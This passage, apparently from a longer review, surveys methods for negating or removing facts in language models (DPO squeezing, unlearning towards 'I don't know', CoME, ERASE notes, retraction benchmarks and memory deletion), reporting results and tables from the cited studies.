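Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unintentional Unalignment* that squeezing disappears in the linear case if training raises one answer while it lowers another. They were studying *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and widens the gap between the preferred one and the rejected one. Developers had noticed that DPO often makes the preferred answer less likely too. Ren and Sutherland suspected that squeezing was the cause, which the proof rules out in the linear case.

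The painter shows why. Suppose she was in fact born in Turin, and that each step against "Rome" comes with an equal step in favour of "Turin". The first adds p_i to the score of every other answer, and the second subtracts p_i from it. These changes cancel, leaving

$$\Delta z_{\text{Turin}} = +1, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{Rome}} = -1, \qquad \Delta z_{\text{others}} = 0$$

One such step gives Rome a probability of 0.28, Milan 0.32, Turin 0.34 and elsewhere 0.06. Milan is still five times as likely as elsewhere, as it was at the start.

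Ren accepts the cancellation for a single step on a single token, but argues that squeezing builds up over longer answers. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model predicts later words in each answer from different preceding words, so the two effects no longer cancel. In Ren's simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, training on random positive sequences made the predictions flatter, and adding an equal number of negative sequences made them more concentrated. City names are short, so squeezing should affect birthplaces less than long answers.

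However, even one-token answers can go wrong outside the linear case. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. They argue that this happens because training also changes the model's internal vectors. The words that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning. Training a model to prefer "Milan" to "Rome" might similarly remove whatever marks both as Italian cities, and so favour a different answer from either, but they didn't test facts of this kind.

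In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For most requests, both the preferred and the rejected answers were refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers the model represented most differently prevented this drop. So a preferred answer helps most when it clearly differs from the answer the developer wants to suppress.

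For a negated fact, the main difficulty is finding a positive example. If the developer knew that the painter was born in Turin, an ordinary edit would be enough, and "not Rome" would add little. If the developer doesn't know the right city, the positive example can still be a reply that doesn't name one.

### Training towards "I don't know"

The most common such reply is a refusal. It comes from research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, ideally leaving the model as it would have been without them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that a model that has forgotten a fact should respond as it does to questions about things it has never read, by admitting ignorance. Unlearning then becomes an ordinary edit with a refusal as its target:

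$$(s, r, o) \rightarrow (s, r, \text{"I don't know"})$$

One study compared five knowledge editors with four methods designed for unlearning. In the main test, Llama 2 7B had to forget 40 of 217 facts about authors and the world. Its score before unlearning was 0.82, which is roughly the share of words in the right answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

| Method | Facts to forget (lower is better) | The same facts, reworded questions (lower is better) | Facts to keep (higher is better) |
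|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on facts to keep | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| DPO, preferring "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

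Gradient ascent, the purest form of suppression in the table, made the model forget everything. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), which compares unlearning methods with knowledge editors, also warns that gradient ascent often destroys a model's general language ability. AlphaEdit had the best balance of the nine methods. It removed most of the targeted information, and the edited model's answers to reworded questions revealed only slightly more.

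ROME and MEMIT also ruined the model, apparently because they made too many separate edits. Unlike ordinary edits, refusals can share a target, so Li and colleagues joined several questions and trained one "I don't know" response for each group. They scored each method by adding the share of facts forgotten to the score on facts to keep, for a maximum of 2. With 80 facts to forget and five questions per group, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64. Gradient ascent combined with training on the facts to keep scored 1.60, and DPO scored 1.12.

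These results depend on the model and on how it learned the facts. With Mistral 7B, AlphaEdit's score on the facts to forget was 0.26. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented contracts and then used AlphaEdit to remove 20 facts about them, it removed those facts but also cut the score on the remaining ones from 1.00 to 0.25.

A model can also score low without admitting ignorance. After unlearning, some models produced random tokens or changed the subject. In one case, the answer after AlphaEdit contained stray tokens such as "times", and the third method in the table led the model to bring up an author's birthplace. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusal for each question before the edit, mentioning the person or thing the question was about. Twenty people rated the answers and found that the new refusals from AlphaEdit and WISE fitted the questions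 better.

Li and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer, which suppression is supposed to minimise. On the facts to be forgotten, it was 0.35 for both AlphaEdit and GRACE, although GRACE had caused very little forgetting. After gradient ascent it was 0.59, even though the model no longer answered anything correctly. Either this measure is unreliable or a model can stop giving an answer without assigning it a much lower probability. Either way, a developer should look at the answers themselves.

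A model that always refuses to answer a question may still hold the false belief. It could learn to say "I don't know" about the painter's birthplace, for example, while still relying on Rome when answering other questions. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that WISE is designed to store edits in a "side memory" so as not to degrade the main one, which means that the original fact stays where it was. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes model editing in general as suppression of behaviour. It cites experiments in which researchers could still find facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT in the model's internal states, or bring them out by rephrasing the question.

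Unlearning also has a different goal from correction. A model that had never read about the painter would have no belief about whether the painter was born in Rome, and might pick up the same mistake from the next text that contains it. The developer knows from the birth certificate that the painter was not born in Rome, and the answer "I don't know" leaves this out.

### Subtracting the old fact while adding the new one

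If the developer does find out where the painter was born, an edit that adds the correct answer may still leave "Rome" in place beside it. In *CoME*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) try to add the new answer and remove the old one at once. In their example, a model attributes a product called Motion to Microsoft, and the edit should change this to Apple.

An editor like MEMIT first looks for a change **δ** to the model's internal state **h** that makes it answer "Apple". CoME runs the same search for "Microsoft", which gives a second change, **δ**′, that would make the old answer even more likely. It then subtracts part of the second from the first:

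$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\delta} - \alpha(\boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta}'')$$

**δ**″ is the part of **δ**′ that points the same way as a combination of both changes. Jung and colleagues assume that **δ**″ contains general language ability, which the model needs to give any sensible answer, so they leave it in. They set α to 0.1 and apply the subtraction only to the 20% of entries where it is largest. The method roughly pairs a suppression step with a positive example, the combination in which squeezing cancels out in the linear case.

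They made 10,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and with PMET, a related editor, and compared the results with and without CoME:

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9% → 99.4% | 88.6% → 91.1% | 73.7% → 73.2% |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.5% → 99.8% | 92.8% → 95.3% | 71.4% → 70.3% |
| Llama 3, MEMIT | 94.9% → 95.7% | 90.5% → 91.3% | 59.6% → 59.0% |
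| Llama 3, PMET | 90.5% → 92.4% | 79.2% → 83.6% | 75.3% → 73.3% |

The gains are small but consistent, and performance on unrelated facts drops slightly. However, CounterFact only tests whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a method can score higher by lowering the old answer's probability, even if the model becomes no more likely to say "Apple". On ZsRE, where the model has to produce the new answer, efficacy with MEMIT rose from 96.7% to 97.3% for GPT-J but fell from 65.5% to 64.5% for Llama 3.

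It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the old fact. When Jung and colleagues left **δ**′ out of the MEMIT version on GPT-J, success on reworded prompts fell back to 88.6%, but leaving it out of the PMET version raised success from 95.3% to 96.6%. They also found that larger values of α improved the edits but damaged more of the model's other knowledge.

Jung and colleagues didn't ask the edited model to judge the old claim, so it may still accept "Microsoft" as well as the new answer, like the fine-tuned models in *The Future of Facts*. They point out that removing an old fact isn't always desirable, because it may still be true of the past. After Messi's move to Inter Miami, a model should stop saying that he plays for Paris Saint-Germain but still know that he used to.

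CoME can't be used unchanged for "not born in Rome" because **δ** requires a new answer. A developer could keep only the subtraction, but that would be suppression without a positive example, and Jung and colleagues didn't test it.

### Denial, suspension of belief or silence

A model that merely stops naming Rome has become silent on the subject. It may still believe the claim in every other respect, so silence is compatible with all four states towards a claim. The open question about the painter's birthplace can't separate them, but three of the true-or-false questions proposed earlier can:

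| Training | Most likely result | Question that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering p(Rome) | Silence about Rome, and after many steps a new belief in Milan | "The painter was born in Milan." A model that answers "True" has gained a belief that nobody chose |
| Refusal as the target | Silence | "The painter was born in the capital of Italy." A model that answers "True" still relies on Rome |
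| Subtracting Rome while adding the true city | A new belief, perhaps next to the old one | "The painter was born in Rome." A model that answers "True" accepts both cities |

These are predictions, because the studies of erasure, refusals and CoME didn't include such questions. The predictions fit the earlier evidence that a model's completions can change while its judgment of whether the claim is true stays the same.

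A developer could instead suppress the verdict, making the model less likely to answer "True" when it judges the claim about Rome. But squeezing would again shift nearly all the lost probability to the most likely alternative, which here is "False". If the model starts with "True" at 0.70, "False" at 0.20 and "Not settled" at 0.10, five steps against "True" bring it to 0.02, with "False" at 0.89 and "Not settled" at 0.10. The model would now usually answer "False", even if the developer only wanted it to suspend belief because the source for Rome was unreliable.

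However, the developer knows which verdict on the claim is right even without knowing where the painter was born. It is "False" if there is a birth certificate from another city, and "Not settled" if the source has merely lost its credibility. Either verdict can serve as the positive example that "not Rome" fails to provide. The developer would still have to suppress "Rome" as an answer to the open question, preferably with a loss that fades as the probability of "Rome" falls, and stop before "Milan" replaces it as the model's answer.

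## Withdrawing a claim in the prompt or in external memory

A developer can correct a model without changing its weights by putting the correction in text that the model reads before it answers. That text can be part of the prompt or come from a store of notes. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches such a store for the entries that most resemble the user's question and copies them into the prompt.

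Notes are ordinary sentences, so they can contain "not", and changing one doesn't require an edit target. If the store contains "The painter was born in Rome", the developer can delete the sentence, which resembles contraction because nothing replaces it, or mark it as false, which records a denial. An end date, as in "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain (until 2023)", keeps an outdated fact as a historical record, which *PACMI* (2026) recommends. One system described in the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps every version of a note, tags the current one, and leaves the others out of normal searches.

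### How ERASE revises its notes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built a system called ERASE that revises its store whenever a new document arrives. Each entry pairs a fact *f* with a history *H*, a list of dates τ and truth values *v*:

$$(f, H), \qquad H = [(\tau_1, v_1), (\tau_2, v_2), \ldots]$$

The system handles a new document in four steps:

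1. **Retrieve.** ERASE finds the stored facts that most resemble the document.
2. **Classify.** A language model decides what the document implies for each of these facts. Take "Mary works in a warehouse". If the document mentions that Mary sorted packages at her UPS job all day, the model should answer "reinforce", and ERASE adds "true" and the date to the history. If Mary went for a jog, the answer is "no change". If she got fired from the warehouse, it is "make false".
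3. **Rewrite.** The model tries to turn each false fact into a true one. After the news that UPS has fired Mary, "Mary and Bob work at UPS" becomes "Bob works at UPS", which saves the half that still holds.
4. **Add.** The model extracts new facts from the document and stores them.

In the third step, the model can also output "no rewrite possible". The old fact then stays in the store, with "false" and the date added to its history. The prompt for answering questions lists each retrieved fact with its history, which shows that the old fact no longer holds. Confusingly, the instruction that follows in the same prompt is to answer "given the above statements are true".

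Rewriting an entry preserves less information than marking it "false". "Bob works at UPS" replaces the old entry and does not mention Mary. Unless the fourth step adds a note about her dismissal, the store does not show whether she works there, and the model has to treat the question as open.

ERASE is designed for changes in the world, so it fits corrections poorly. Its prompts describe every stored fact as "previously true", which would be wrong for the painter, who was not born in Rome. It also has no label for suspending belief. Li and colleagues use "make false" for any document that makes a fact less likely, even if the document doesn't strictly contradict the fact. News that the only source for Rome is unreliable could therefore lead ERASE to mark that birthplace as false.

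### How well the revised notes work

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on 1,149 news articles and on 100 artificial conversations between characters whose jobs and families change. After the last news article, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than with ordinary RAG for Mixtral 8x7B and about 6 points higher for Llama 3 8B. For the conversations, they separated changes that a character states directly from changes that the model has to infer:

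| Model and method | Stated, one change | Stated, two or more | Inferred, one change | Inferred, two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, RAG with whole passages | 56.7% | 50.9% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| Mixtral, RAG with separate facts | 51.5% | 52.7% | 18.0% | 30.2% |
| Mixtral, ERASE | 59.1% | 57.9% | 20.1% | 27.2% |
| Mixtral, full conversation in the prompt | 71.6% | 75.7% | 43.2% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, RAG with whole passages | 57.8% | 55.2% | 22.2% | 26.8% |
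| Llama 3, RAG with separate facts | 62.6% | 62.0% | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3, ERASE | 65.3% | 65.2% | 26.5% | 31.7% |

The rows with separate facts are the best comparison, because that method stores the same kind of notes but never revises them. Revision added 5 to 8 points for Mixtral on stated changes, but only about 3 points for Llama 3. Much of Llama 3's advantage over ordinary RAG came from splitting the text into facts.

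Revision hardly helped with inferred changes, many of which involve negated facts. If Bob mentions a new job, it follows that Jane is no longer his coworker, although nobody has said so. In the published version of the paper, Li and colleagues reviewed a sample of errors from the news test and found that the most common cause was failure to retrieve the stored facts that needed changing. A search for similar sentences may not find a note about Jane when the new document is about Bob's employer.

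Users often leave such consequences unstated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without denying it. For instance, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The models then had to say whether the user still cycled to work, reject a request that assumed so, and suggest a suitable commute. The paper tested existing models and memory systems, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best of them was right 55.2% of the time.

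The ERASE results don't show how reliably a model follows a "false" mark. The right answer to some of the news questions is "no", such as whether someone is still a company's chief executive, but Li and colleagues don't report these questions separately. The results do show that the store remained useful for questions about the past. When asked at the end of the news stream what had been true at the start, Mixtral was right 64.8% of the time with ERASE and 58.2% with ordinary RAG.

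### Withdrawing a statement during a conversation

A user can take back something they told a model, but can't delete it. Park and colleagues, who found that models often abandoned a correct choice when one of two reasons for it was removed, also studied retractions that should lead a model to suspend belief. They used two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter, and tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families.

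In a typical problem, the model reads that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher. It then has to say whether "Milo is an animal" is true, false or unknown. After it answers, the user withdraws one of the premises and repeats the question. Without "Milo is a cat", the right answer changes from "True" to "Unknown". Without "Anna is a teacher", it stays "True". These are the average scores:

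| Test | Correct before the retraction | Should keep the answer | Should change to "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, immediate answer | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| FOLIO, brief reasoning first | | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter, immediate answer | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |
| ProofWriter, brief reasoning first | | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The 81.3% on FOLIO may overstate how well the models suspend belief. A model that answered "Unknown" after every retraction would score 100% in that column and zero in the one before it, and the 30.9% suggests that many models were doing something like this. On ProofWriter, the models failed to change to "Unknown" more than half the time.

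Failing models sometimes kept their old answer and sometimes switched to the opposite one, but the scores don't separate these two errors. In one ProofWriter example, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B wrote that nothing in the remaining text supported the claim, and then answered "False". They used the closed-world reading, which treats whatever is missing as false, when the question called for the open-world reading. Park and colleagues picked this example because many models got it wrong, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

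In a smaller test, *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026), some models kept asserting a conclusion after the premises that supported it were removed. The correct answer was then "Uncertain". Qwen3-4B never switched to it, while Phi-4-mini did so two thirds of the time. Qwen3-0.6B got every removal right, but only because it answered "Uncertain" to everything. The test had 20 or 30 problems per model, and only some of them involved removals.

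Park and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, which correctly changed its answer to "Unknown" in 15% of the ProofWriter cases and 91% of the FOLIO cases. Dhanda's removals also came from ProofWriter, so the two studies agree. Failure to change the answer seems to depend on the problems as much as on the model, so a model that handles one kind of retraction well may not handle another.

Reasoning before answering helped some models a great deal, raising Qwen3-32B's score for changing its answer to "Unknown" on ProofWriter from 23.6% to 83.4%. Instructing models to judge only from the remaining evidence helped little. Across four datasets, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should stay the same and 1.9 points when it should change. Fine-tuning five of the models on ProofWriter retractions raised these two scores on that dataset by 53 and 34 points, respectively. But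 training on the simpler task of choosing a candidate raised the ProofWriter scores by only 2 to 3 points, so the models may have learned patterns specific to one dataset rather than how to reconsider evidence.

### An old statement next to a new one

A store that only adds notes will often supply an old statement along with its correction. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much harm the old statement does. Their benchmark consists of invented updates, written as numbered statements, in which a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. An early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one that Thomas Kyd wrote it, in which case the right answer is Thomas Kyd.

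For each of 74 questions with such a conflict, they built two prompts of four statements each. One contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other contained the newest statement, the obsolete one and two unrelated ones. Both prompts included the rule that statements with higher numbers replace those with lower numbers.

| Model | Newest statement and three unrelated | Newest, obsolete and two unrelated | Answers that changed from right to wrong |
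|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% | 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% | 9 |

In all 50 harmful changes, the model gave the obsolete answer. The two prompts had the same number of statements, so the extra length of a crowded prompt can't explain the drop. Length may still matter. In a separate test, when Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was always present.

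The study tested only two Qwen models on one synthetic benchmark, with Qwen3's reasoning mode turned off. The gap between the two models suggests that stronger ones may do much better. Poikarayil and colleagues also point out a confound. The obsolete statements were often true in the real world, while the updates were absurd, such as Swedish becoming the official language of Japan. The models may have answered "Japanese" because it matched what they had learned in training, not because they tend to pick old notes. Testing with invented people and places would separate the two explanations.

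These prompts did not mark the obsolete statement as false, so the models had to infer that from the numbering. Removing the statement from the prompt prevented some of the errors, and an explicit mark like the one in ERASE might have done so too.

An earlier version of the prompt encouraged the answer "UNKNOWN", which is what a developer might want for the painter. With that prompt, Qwen2.5 answered "UNKNOWN" to 46 of the 74 questions when given only the newest statement, even though the statement contained the answer.

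### What remains after deleting a note

Deleting a note may leave copies of it. Memory systems for AI agents use a language model to summarize conversations and extract facts from them, and later notes draw on earlier ones. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), 2,795 messages produced 967 derived notes. Deleting a message doesn't delete the notes derived from it, and one popular system, mem0, copied the text of deleted notes into its history table. *MemCut* (2026) reports that after the only message stating a fact was deleted, the LightMem system could still answer 90% of questions about facts involving time and 30% of questions about facts that depended on a chain of relations.

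Even a perfect deletion leaves the model's weights unchanged. When Poikarayil and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 no notes, it correctly answered 19 of the 26 questions without a conflict and none of the 74 with one, as we would expect if it relied on its training. If a model learned in training that the painter was born in Rome, deleting the note about Rome will probably not stop it from giving that answer.

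One way around this is to keep such facts out of the weights from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* describes models that look up certain facts in a database, because training never rewarded them for predicting those facts from memory. Deleting a database entry should then remove much more of the model's knowledge, but the approach requires training a new model.

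For an existing model, the developer has to add a note that contradicts what the weights encode. This can work very well. When the prompt contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones, both Qwen models gave the updated answer every time, even though it was absurd. But each of those notes supplied a new answer. A note such as "The painter was not born in Rome" puts the word "Rome" in the prompt without supplying a replacement, and it depends on the model handling "not" correctly, which models often fail to do.

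A longer note can avoid part of the problem by answering the open question: "Her birth certificate names a town other than Rome. Nobody has established which." If the source for Rome is merely unreliable, the note can be "Her birthplace is uncertain, and Rome is one possibility." A standard editor accepts only a prompt and a target, so it has no separate place for these two messages.

Weight edits have some practical advantages over notes. A note has no effect if the search misses it or the model runs without the store. Notes make every prompt longer, and keeping them consistent takes work. With Mixtral, ERASE used about 42,000 tokens to process one piece of a conversation and 1,700 to answer a question. But a developer can read a note, check who changed it and restore the old version, none of which is easy with a change to millions of weights.

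For now, a note seems better than an edit for a negated fact. Negated edits often made models assert what the training sentence denied. A model that ignores the "not" in a note could make the same mistake, but the developer can reword the note in a minute. None of these researchers gave a model the same negated facts both as notes and as edits, so the size of the advantage is unknown.
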